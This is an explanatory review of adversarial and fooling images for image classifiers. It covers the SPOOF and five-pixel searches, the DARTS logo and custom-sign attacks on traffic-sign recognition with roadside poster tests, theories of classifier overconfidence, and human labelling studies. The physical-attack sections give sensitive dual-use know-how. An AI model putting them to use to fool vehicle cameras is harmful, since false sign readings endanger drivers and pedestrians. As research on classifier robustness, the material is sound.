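At equal budgets, SPOOF clearly outperforms the two older methods only on ResNet-50. On AlexNet, both older methods reached higher confidence and fooled about 99% of the classes. SPOOF's advantages are that it is simple, leaves most of the image blank and runs faster. Its AlexNet experiment took 0.2 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for static and 74 hours for patterns at the same budget.

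The table also shows that a newer design isn't necessarily harder to fool. ViT-B/16, from 2020, is the most recent of the three networks and the easiest to fool with static, while ResNet-50 is the hardest to fool with either of the older methods. Three networks are too few to show that transformers in general are weaker, and all three are now old.

Starting from a white canvas also led to high confidence but took somewhat more queries. Starting from random pixels gave the weakest results, though ViT-B/16 was still easy to fool.

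On MNIST, SPOOF reached 99.68% confidence on LeNet with about an eighth of the queries that the 2014 methods needed. Gupta and colleagues plot the search for 500 queries. The search changed 21.08% of the pixels, or about 165 out of 784. Each accepted change alters at most one pixel, so if the search ended at 500 queries, about a third of the random changes must have raised the target's probability, which is often enough for the search to work without a gradient.

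Gupta and colleagues also retrained the three networks with fooling images as an extra class, but SPOOF still reached high confidence when given a larger budget.

### Five pixels on a blank background

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, argued that many earlier fooling images contain traces of the target, like the stitching on the baseball. A network that responds to stitching is making an understandable mistake. To exclude such traces, they allowed the attacker only a single-colour background and a few altered pixels, and called the results sparse fooling images.

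The main method is differential evolution, a search that keeps 500 candidates. For a grey image with five altered pixels, each candidate is a list of five positions and five grey levels. To make a new candidate, the search picks three others at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. The new candidate replaces an old one if the classifier gives the new one a higher probability for the target class. On MNIST, the search ran for 1,000 rounds.

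Five pixels on a black background could make a convolutional network output any of the ten digits with 99% or 100% confidence. These figures are the best of ten attempts per digit, which is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying but doesn't show how often a single attempt works. For a network made only of fully connected layers, the best confidence ranged from 13% for the digit 3 to 100% for 1 and 5.

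Kumano and colleagues attribute the fooling to max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and discards its exact location. Their evidence is mixed. A similar network without max pooling resisted fooling on a grey background for every digit except 2, but on a black background it was fooled with 100% confidence for all ten digits. They also consider a capsule network, which tracks how parts are arranged, more robust because its confidence never rose above 21%. But its average confidence on real digits was only 20%, so the low figures do not show much resistance.

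A linear classifier shows when so few pixels can be enough. On a black background with the constant at zero, the score is the sum of the weights at the inked pixels, so the attacker inks the $k$ pixels with the largest positive weights, $w_{(1)}$ to $w_{(k)}$. To reach confidence $\tau$, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{(i)} \geq \ln \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For 90% confidence, the right-hand side is about 2.2. If every positive weight is 0.05, the attacker must ink 44 pixels. Five pixels are enough only if their weights average at least 0.44, so the attack depends on a classifier that relies heavily on a few pixels. Kumano and colleagues argue that almost all linear classifiers meet the condition, but their example allows pixel values up to 255. A classifier trained on such values would normally have much smaller weights, so the example makes the condition seem easier to meet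 than it is.

The method also worked on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Altering five pixels on a black image gave an average confidence of 99% for each of the ten classes on VGG16, a common convolutional network. The method failed for almost every class against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where five pixels are about 0.01% of the image. The one success that Kumano and colleagues describe was a grey image with ten altered pixels, which the network classified as a centipede with 91% confidence. Gupta and colleagues say that the method failed on ImageNet, which is true of almost every class. SPOOF succeeds on ImageNet partly because it can alter far more pixels, usually between about 600 and 1,800.

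As with static on ImageNet, a failed search doesn't prove that no fooling image exists. On a blue background, differential evolution never got VGG16 above 0% for the class "car", even with 125 altered pixels. Kumano and colleagues then used gradients to look for a mostly blue image that produces nearly the same internal activity in the network as a photograph of a car. They found images that the network labels as cars, though with more altered pixels.

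### Starting from a logo or a blank sign

The attacker can also start with an object that people recognise, provided it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) did this against a classifier that sorts images of 32 by 32 pixels into 43 types of German traffic sign. Like a digit classifier, it has no output for "none of these". A separate detector first looks for circles in the camera's picture and passes each one to the classifier. Some of these circles will be logos or advertisements, so the system discards any label with low confidence.

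Unaltered logos seldom get past this check. In an earlier short account of the work, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, in *Rogue Signs* (2018), give the example of a logo that the classifier labelled "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, too low for the system to accept. The label for a logo also tends to change with the angle and the light. The attacker therefore has to make the label both confident and stable, which leads to this problem:

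$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} f\left(\tau_i(x + M\delta)\right) + \max\left(\lVert \delta \rVert, L\right)$$

Here $x$ is the starting image, $\delta$ is the change, and $f$ is the logit gap from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The mask $M$ confines the change to the sign itself. Each $\tau_i$ alters the viewpoint, brightness and size at random, and averaging over many of them (128 in the standard setting) favours changes that work under all these conditions. The last term penalises large changes, but shrinking a change below $L$ does not lower the penalty further, because printing would lose a very faint pattern.

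In the logo attack, the penalty keeps the logo looking much like the original. Sitawarin and colleagues took seven logos and 20 random target signs for each. The attack succeeded in 85.71% of the 140 cases, and 65.07% of the results still had the target label after further random distortions. When the same method started from 22 high-resolution images of real traffic signs, it succeeded in 54.34% of cases, or 36.65% after distortions. The out-of-domain attack was therefore easier in this test, but seven logos are a small sample. The in-domain success rate was also much higher, at 99.07%, on the low-resolution signs of the standard test set, so success depends heavily on the choice of images.

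In the custom-sign attack, the attacker starts with a blank coloured disc and chooses a shape, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!". The optimiser may fill the shape with any colours, with no penalty for the size of the change. This attack worked less often than the logo attack in digital tests, apparently because restricting where the attacker may paint limits the attack more than restricting how much.

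For the physical tests, Sitawarin and colleagues printed two examples of each type as posters 30 inches across, fixed them to a roadside pole and drove towards them at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away, with a camera behind the windscreen. The classifier output the target label in 96.51% of frames with a detected sign for the custom signs, 92.82% for altered traffic signs and 52.50% for the logos. They printed examples that had done well in simulation, so the figures show what a careful attacker can achieve, and two posters of each type are too few to rank the attacks. They suspect that the logos did worse because one of them had a difficult target, while the altered traffic signs involved changing one speed limit into another, which is easy.

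The posters also worked on a second network that the attack had not used. On the same videos, the best custom sign got the target label in 97.71% of frames and the best logo in 32.73%.

### Why an innocent-looking object suits an attacker

An attacker who alters traffic signs needs a real sign in the right place, whereas a logo or an advertisement can go almost anywhere, including on a stretch of road with no signs. It is also less likely to attract attention. People may notice that someone has tampered with a stop sign, and the road authority has a reason to replace it, but people are unlikely to check whether a car would classify a poster as a stop sign. A driver who sees only a logo also has no warning that the car may brake.

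Static is less suitable in the street because a poster of it looks odd. It might work better where no one looks at the image closely, or where people can't tell what it is for. Nguyen and colleagues imagined an attacker presenting noise to a system that recognises faces or fingerprints, and web pages whose background patterns mislead an image search engine.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a later test on a commercial driver-assistance camera, the Mobileye 630 PRO. A printed lottery advertisement caused the camera to report a speed limit. The winning numbers already looked like speed-limit signs, so the only change was to replace a 35, which the device does not recognise, with a 30, which it does. The case is less clear-cut than a logo because people also read the number as 30. The camera's error was to treat it as a speed limit, whereas people can tell from the setting that it is a lottery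 number.

Not every attacker benefits from this freedom. Sitawarin and colleagues note that out-of-domain attacks may be of little interest against content moderation, presumably because someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has to start with that picture.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested false signs only on a camera system, and they point out that a car's other sensors might show that a sign doesn't fit its surroundings.

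### What the searches cost

The number of queries varies enormously. On MNIST, SPOOF needed at most a few hundred and the 2014 methods about eight times as many, while five-pixel images took about 500,000 per attempt (500 candidates over 1,000 rounds). On ImageNet, searches usually took between 2,000 and 50,000 queries per class, but the ten-pixel centipede took about 30 million. Most of the difference comes from the limits the researchers chose, since finding a non-digit with only five altered pixels takes far more queries than finding any non-digit that works.

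These figures aren't comparable with the 40 gradients of a basic in-domain attack on MNIST, because a query returns only the target's probability, whereas a gradient shows how all 784 pixels affect it. Gradient ascent is a fairer comparison, but Nguyen and colleagues say only that it reaches 99.99% quickly on AlexNet, without giving the number of steps. The DARTS attacks use gradients and take about 60 seconds each on one graphics processor, with up to 3,000 steps and 128 distorted copies per step. This computation helps the attacks still work when the angle and light change, and the same procedure applies to both real traffic signs and logos.

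### What keeps the result from being a digit

MAP-Elites, gradient ascent and SPOOF maximise only the classifier's confidence in the target digit. Their objectives don't include whether people would see a digit in the image, so if a well-drawn 7 had the highest confidence, the search could produce one. Nguyen and colleagues classed their images as unrecognisable after looking at them.

Some methods have other limits that make a digit unlikely to appear. Five pixels are too few to draw most digits, and the penalty in the logo attack keeps the result close to the logo. SPOOF has no such limit. It changed 165 pixels on MNIST, while a stroke two pixels wide and 20 long, which would pass for a 1, takes only 40. Its images contain no digits because nothing in the search favors placing the changed pixels in a line.

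Patterns come closer than static to resembling the target class. A vertical bar that the classifier labels as a 1 may be a fooling image or an actual 1, depending on its length, its thickness and the viewer. Some of the evolved ImageNet patterns, including those for strawberry and chain-link fence, resemble their target once the viewer knows the label. A confidence score can't distinguish these cases from static, so an attacker who needs to be sure that nobody will see the target has to show the image to people.

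Requiring that the image not look like a digit adds almost no work for the attacker on ordinary networks, because a search that only maximises confidence rarely produces a recognisable digit. This is a property of the classifier and could change. If adding the strokes of a 7 were the fastest way to raise the score for 7, the same search would draw a 7. The label would then be correct, and the attacker would need to add a term to the objective to avoid drawing a 7.

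## Why classifiers are confident about inputs unlike their training data

Attacks that use non-digit images succeed because classifiers respond confidently to many images that contain no digit, and ordinary training does not prevent this. Training lowers the average of $-\log p_y(x)$ over the 60,000 training images, where $y$ is the digit shown in image $x$. All of these images show digits, so the classifier's outputs for static do not affect the loss.

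### Whether the missing "none" option is to blame

A classifier with no option for "none of these" arguably makes no mistake when it labels static as a 7. $p_7(x)$ estimates the probability that an image shows a 7, given that it shows one of the ten digits. Static shows no digit, so there is no correct value to compare $p_7(x)$ with.

A softmax classifier's top label will always be a digit, but it doesn't have to assign that label 99.99% confidence. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, when an input belongs to none of the classes, a softmax classifier should spread its probability almost evenly across them, and ten separate yes-or-no classifiers should each output a probability near zero.

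A softmax classifier can assign equal probability to all ten digits by producing ten equal logits, but no training image has this even spread as its target. Training favors a large gap between the correct digit's logit and the others, because the loss on a correctly classified digit keeps falling as confidence rises, from 0.105 at 90% to 0.001 at 99.9%.

A better test is to replace softmax with ten separate sigmoid outputs. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, turns each logit into its own probability, and the ten probabilities need not add up to one. Training also gives each output plenty of negative examples. For example, about nine-tenths of the training images are not 7s. If the forced choice were the whole problem, this change should solve it.

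Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% with softmax and 68% with sigmoids. The comparison is a little unfair to the sigmoids, because several of them can exceed 0.5 at once and any one is enough for an error. Even so, most of the errors remained when the network could reject all ten digits. Each digit's negative examples in training were all other digits, so the network had never had to reject noise.

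Schott and colleagues also added a constant to each exponential in the softmax formula, so that the probabilities become nearly even when all ten exponentials are small. This did not improve the results of ordinary convolutional networks on unrecognisable images. Presumably at least one logit is large on such images, so the constant makes little difference. If so, we still need to explain why a logit would be large when the image shows nothing recognisable.

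### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this confidence to the networks being too linear. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixels, so moving an image twice as far in a direction that raises the score raises it by twice as much. The score keeps rising in that direction even after the image stops looking like a digit.

Deep networks behave similarly because designers choose units that are easy to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A network built from such units divides the space of inputs into regions and applies one linear rule in each. Far from the training data, these regions can be very large.

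Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a 4 and moved it along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The ten logits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels stayed the same over long stretches of the path. The predictions became extreme as the image stopped looking like a digit. Goodfellow shows the same pattern for a photograph of a car.

The noise experiment covered several classifiers:

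| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with sigmoids, MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with softmax, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear classifier's result shows that the problem can occur even in a shallow model, although the deep network did worse. The radial basis function (RBF) network avoids the problem altogether. It compares an image with stored templates, and its response weakens as the image gets further from them.

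The obvious alternative, an RBF network, generalises poorly to digits that differ from its templates, because each RBF unit responds only near one point. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper RBF networks, the ones that resisted small perturbations made many errors even on the training images. A linear unit responds to everything in a given direction, which helps it recognise new digits but also makes it respond to static.

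However, each pixel value in the noise came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of the values lie outside the valid range from 0 to 1. A typical sample is at an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from a blank image, the same distance as a fully inked image. The experiment therefore tests inputs that are far from any digit and that no camera could produce.

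The labels were also very uneven. On MNIST, the softmax network labeled 45.3% of its errors as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, it labeled almost half as frogs, and five classes, including trucks and airplanes, never appeared in thousands of noise samples. But an attacker can still reach a chosen class by adding one gradient step to the noise. An attempt counted as a success if the network gave the chosen class at least 50% confidence. On CIFAR-10, one step always succeeded for trucks and succeeded 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. An attacker who keeps drawing new noise would therefore need about four attempts on average to get an airplane.

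The linear account also predicts that different networks will make similar mistakes, since they would all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same images. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with digits altered to fool the maxout network. When the linear classifier also misclassified a digit, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The RBF network, when it was also wrong, chose the maxout network's label 54.3% of the time.

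Linearity alone can't explain why altered images fool classifiers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs two artificial classes of 100-by-100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. The usual attack turns an image from one class into a real member of the other, so the classifier's new label is correct. Whether a small change can fool a linear classifier therefore also depends on the data. The example is less of a problem for the linear explanation of non-digits, because a linear score still becomes extreme at points far from both classes.

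### A theorem about distant inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the idea into a theorem. It covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or similar units, and max or average pooling. Such a network has finitely many linear regions, and in region $l$ its logits are

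$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

The matrix $V^l$ has one row of weights per class. Suppose that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a multiplier $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

If an attacker multiplies all the pixels of almost any starting image by $\alpha$, the classifier's confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

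The proof follows the ray of points $\alpha x$ outwards. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region, each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The condition on the rows ensures that two classes tie for the largest slope only in exceptional directions. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since an ordinarily trained network is very unlikely to violate it.

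Suppose a network has two classes, 7 and "other digit", and its logits along some ray are $(2\alpha, 0)$. Its confidence in 7 is then $1/(1+e^{-2\alpha})$.

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Logits | Confidence in 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 0.98 |
| 5 | (10, 0) | 0.99995 |

The image at $\alpha = 5$ has the same pattern as the image at $\alpha = 1$ with more contrast, so it looks no more like a 7. If the score starts lower, reaching the same confidence only takes a larger $\alpha$. For example, if $a = 2\alpha - 3$, the confidence is 0.27 at $\alpha = 1$ but still reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 6.5$. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of making confidence less extreme, also only increases the $\alpha$ needed.

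Hein and colleagues proved that RBF networks, by contrast, assign each of the ten digits a probability arbitrarily close to 10% when an image is far enough from every training image.

According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the outer regions extend indefinitely because there are no data outside the training range to make the network form further boundaries. The network therefore keeps applying the rule from the edge of the data. The paper fits small ReLU networks to the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. More training points greatly reduced the error, mostly by improving the positions of the bends that the network already had. Outside the interval, such a network continues in a straight line. If it kept the curve's slope at the edge, which is 6, it would output 51 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 100. The calculation is the same inside and outside the data, so the output does not show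 that the input is outside the training range.

### Inside the pixel range

An attacker can't follow the ray indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. Two valid MNIST images are never more than 28 apart in $L_2$ distance, and the theorem doesn't establish how far along the ray an input must be for the classifier to be confident. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, so it can't by itself explain a fooling image with valid pixels.

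They therefore tested this in practice by finding the smallest multiplier that gave 99.9% confidence on images of uniform random noise. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Most of the multiplied images had pixel values outside the valid range, so they also tested the images with those values clipped. On MNIST, 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%, and the share was even higher on the other datasets. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result for clipped images.

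The results are more complicated for images whose pixel values were not multiplied. The next table shows the MNIST network's average confidence in its top digit.

| Input | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 99.1% |
| EMNIST, an extension of MNIST to handwritten letters | 82.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 49.2% |
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% |
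| The same kind of noise, altered by up to 0.3 per pixel | 100.0% |

Letters got much higher confidence than noise, even though noise is farther from the training data, so confidence does not simply grow with distance. Letters share many strokes with digits, and some, such as O, could pass for digits. The noise reached full confidence only after 200 steps of projected gradient descent, which maximised the confidence in whichever digit was easiest. Hein and colleagues saw nothing resembling a digit in the results.

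The direction of the change evidently matters more than the distance, and the linear example from the previous sections shows why. Inking only the pixels with positive weights gave a score of 19.6, whereas uniform random static typically scores about 0.4 above or below zero, a confidence of about 0.6 in one class or the other. Both images are valid. An image with many pixels can reach a very large score without any pixel exceeding full ink, but random static rarely does.

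*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) also considers inputs closer to the training data. It defines the problem as a classifier labelling every possible input after training on only a small subset of them. It predicts that overconfidence is most likely where inputs are ambiguous in meaning or where the structure of the data is unstable. The result for letters fits this prediction, but the result for multiplied noise fits the linear account better. The two accounts may well describe different kinds of non-digit.

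Classifiers can be fooled even when the theorem doesn't apply to them. It doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, but SPOOF fooled a vision transformer for every class.

### Learning what separates a 3 from an 8

The linear account explains how scores grow, but does little to explain why training settles on rules that are so easy to satisfy. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the reason is that the classifiers are discriminative models, which learn only the probability of each label given an image. Such a model divides the whole space of images among the classes, so the region for 3 may be much larger than the part that contains actual 3s. An image in this region that is far from any boundary can be classified as a 3 with high confidence without being near a real 3.

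A generative model learns what the images themselves look like. The relation between the two is Bayes' rule, written here for 3 and 8:

$$\log \frac{p(3 \mid x)}{p(8 \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(x \mid 3)}{p(x \mid 8)} + \log \frac{p(3)}{p(8)}$$

The discriminative model needs only the left-hand side, which depends on how much better one digit fits than the other. Suppose an image of static has a density of $10^{-500}$ among 3s and $10^{-505}$ among 8s. It is extremely unlikely as either digit, but 100,000 times more likely as a 3 than as an 8. If the two digits are equally common and the image must be one of them, the correct probability of a 3 is 99.999%.

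This gives the original objection some support. A classifier could report low confidence on static, but even a perfect estimate of the label's probability needn't be low there. Goodfellow and colleagues' requirement that the probability be spread evenly across the classes is an additional one, and to meet it a model needs some measure of whether the image is plausible. A generative model has such a measure in $p(x)$, the total density of the image over all the classes, and could reduce its confidence when $p(x)$ is low. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this idea on ImageNet in 2014 because generative models did not yet scale to such images, but Schott and colleagues later used it to build a defence for MNIST.

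Learning to model images does not by itself protect a classifier against altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative network that misread only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits but 97.5% of digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel.

A classifier that only has to separate 3s from 8s can look for ink on the left, where an 8 closes its two loops and a 3 leaves them open. It outputs 8 if it finds ink there and 3 if it doesn't. This rule may work well on handwriting, but it labels a blank page as a 3 and a single vertical line down the left side as an 8.

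With ten digits the classifier needs more features, but it still doesn't need to check that all the parts of a digit are present. If three features each add 4 to the score for the digit 8, a real 8 with all three scores 12. In a linear sum, an image with only one of those features at three times its usual strength also scores 12. Repeating a feature can have the same effect if the network adds up responses from different parts of the image.

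Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned the overall structure of objects should be less confident about an image of many repeated remote-control buttons. In their evolved images, repetition often raised confidence instead, so they concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features. Different runs of the evolutionary algorithm also produced different patterns for the same class, which suggests that many different features can be enough for a network to assign that class.

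### What training leaves unchanged

The strokes that distinguish one digit from another explain a classifier's confidence about bars better than its confidence about static. Classifiers may be confident about static partly because most combinations of pixels never appear in digits. In *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, Skycak trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and computed the input pattern that would most excite individual neurons. The patterns looked like random noise, even for the output neurons. He then averaged the training images, weighting each by how strongly it excited the neuron, and these averages looked much more like what he had expected from a digit classifier.

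His explanation is that training starts from random weights and corrects them only as far as the digits require. For a training image $x$, the change to a first-layer neuron's weight on pixel $i$ is proportional to $x_i$. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, plain gradient descent therefore leaves its weight at the random starting value. It also leaves unchanged the weights' component along any pattern of pixels that is perpendicular to all the training images. An attacker can ink such pixels or patterns and use whatever effect the leftover random weights have.

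The argument is weaker for networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training and so gradually removes the leftovers. It is also weaker for convolutional networks, which use the same filters everywhere in the image, so training on the centre also changes how they respond to the corners. Skycak's patterns for the later layers are only approximate, because the method multiplies the weights along each path and ignores which neurons would switch off.

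### Real features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different source for the patterns. They argue that datasets contain features that really do predict the label but mean nothing to people. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

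$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training uses it anyway, because it helps to predict the labels.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

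| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the new networks got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a network that relied on the visible animal would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

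Researchers still dispute how much this explanation covers. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for altered images that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people also use, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are real features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

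The evidence above concerns small changes to real images. The closest evidence about inputs that people can't recognise comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They kept the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs that mattered most for the network's confidence and replaced the rest with a uniform value. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough for 99% confidence in the original label. What remained looked like scattered dots. Every remaining pixel came unchanged from a real photograph, with nothing added by an attacker.

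Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only these dots, and the networks were almost as accurate on the dots from test images as ordinary networks are on whole photographs. They concluded that the dots are valid statistical patterns in the dataset. But the original network chose which pixels to keep, so their positions may encode its prediction, and a new network could learn to classify images from those positions. The dots were also specific to the network that selected them. One network classified its own dots with 94.8% accuracy, but three others were only 26% to 29% accurate on the same images.

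For non-digits, useful features can explain why a meaningless pattern pushes the score towards a particular class and why some fooling images work on several networks, but they can't explain why one such pattern is enough when the rest of the digit is missing. A feature's usefulness is an average over real images, where the pattern normally appears with the rest of the object, so it doesn't limit the score when the pattern appears alone.

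## What people see in the two kinds of input

The definitions of both attacks depend on what people see in the image, but few experimenters check this. They usually rely on the perturbation budget for altered digits and on their own impression of the images for non-digits. Several groups have shown such images to larger numbers of people, and their results suggest that neither method is always reliable.

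### Small changes that turn one digit into another

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reversed the usual attack. They looked for a change within the budget that makes people see a different digit while the classifier keeps its old answer. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier fails to respond to a change that matters. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work. In their definition, $O(x)$ is the label that people give an image and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. If both labels are correct for the original image $x$, an altered image $x^*$ qualifies when

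$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq \bot, \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for a "garbage class" of images that people cannot label as any digit. An out-of-domain attack needs an image $x'$ with $O(x') = \bot$ and $f(x') = t$.

Jacobsen and colleagues use an extreme case to show how resistance to attack can cause this failure. A classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its answer under attack, but it also ignores a real change of digit. A more realistic example is a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 into full ink and the rest into blank paper. This step removes most small perturbations, but it can also make an image people read as a 4 identical to one they read as a 1.

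To turn an 8 into a 3 by changing few pixels, both groups searched the training set for the closest image of another digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The pixels that differ between the two images form clusters, some of which don't affect the digit's identity. The algorithm tries every combination of clusters, and a generative model scores how plausible each result is as the new digit. The successful images differed from the originals by about 26 pixels on average. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the algorithm moves the pixel values towards those of the other image as far as the budget allows. Neither search uses the classifier under test. One of Tramèr's group also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

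Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people each label 100 images, half of them unaltered. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new digit.

| Change to the digit | Automatic search | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not applicable |
| $L_0$, about 26 pixels | 55% | not reported |
| $L_\infty$, up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| $L_\infty$, up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

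Guessing can't explain these figures. A rater guessing among ten digits would pick any particular one 10% of the time, but all the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images.

However, the figures of 55% and 21% may be slightly too high. Jacobsen and colleagues report in the text of their 2019 paper that 48 and 14 images out of 100 met the 70% rule. For the $L_0$ search, they also report that 34 images kept their original digit and that the raters reached no consensus on 18. Adding 48 to these gives 100, while adding 55 would give 107. The higher figures probably count whichever digit got the most votes, without requiring 70%.

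Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to several classifiers. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network output the digit that people now saw in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. This comparison is weak because it used only about 21 images, and the undefended network also scored 0% in the 2019 paper. A better test used networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, which agreed with people about the altered digits less often as the training budget increased.

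### How the usual score goes wrong

Standard tests of in-domain attacks assume that an image within the budget still shows its original digit. If it doesn't, the score can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that an attacker alters a 4 in order to get the label 9:

| People see | Classifier outputs | Usual score | Compared with what people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Classifier resisted | Correct |
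| 4 | 9 | Attack succeeded | Wrong |
| 9 | 4 | Classifier resisted | Wrong |
| 9 | 9 | Attack succeeded | Correct |
| No digit | 4 | Classifier resisted | Should have rejected the image |
| No digit | 9 | Attack succeeded | Out-of-domain attack |

A robust accuracy that is too high is therefore a bad sign. A classifier gets credit for a test digit only if it keeps the original label on every image within the budget. If people see a new digit in at least one such image for 21% of the test digits, a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most 79%, or 86% if the stricter count of 14 is right. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3% at this budget. This suggests that the network keeps the original label on some images where people see a new digit, but it isn't conclusive, because the 89.3% was measured only against known attacks and the human study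 used a small sample of digits.

The case is much clearer at a budget of 0.4. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested comes with a valid mathematical proof that at least 87% of the test digits keep their original label under any change of that size. But hand editing within the same budget changed the digit that people saw in 88% of attempts, so the guaranteed label is often wrong. A classifier that agreed with people could not have a guarantee much above 12%. On the 100 automatically altered images, the defended network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

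In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had already compared ordinary attacks with changes designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. They recruited 399 participants in the United States and asked each to sort 25 images into ten classes. No participant saw both the original and an altered version of an image. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the original label. Guessing would give 10%.

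| Images and distance | Participants | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_0$, just under 5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ of 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ of 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand while watching the network's output. For the photographs, an algorithm raised or lowered a measure of structural similarity to the original while keeping the distance within its limit.

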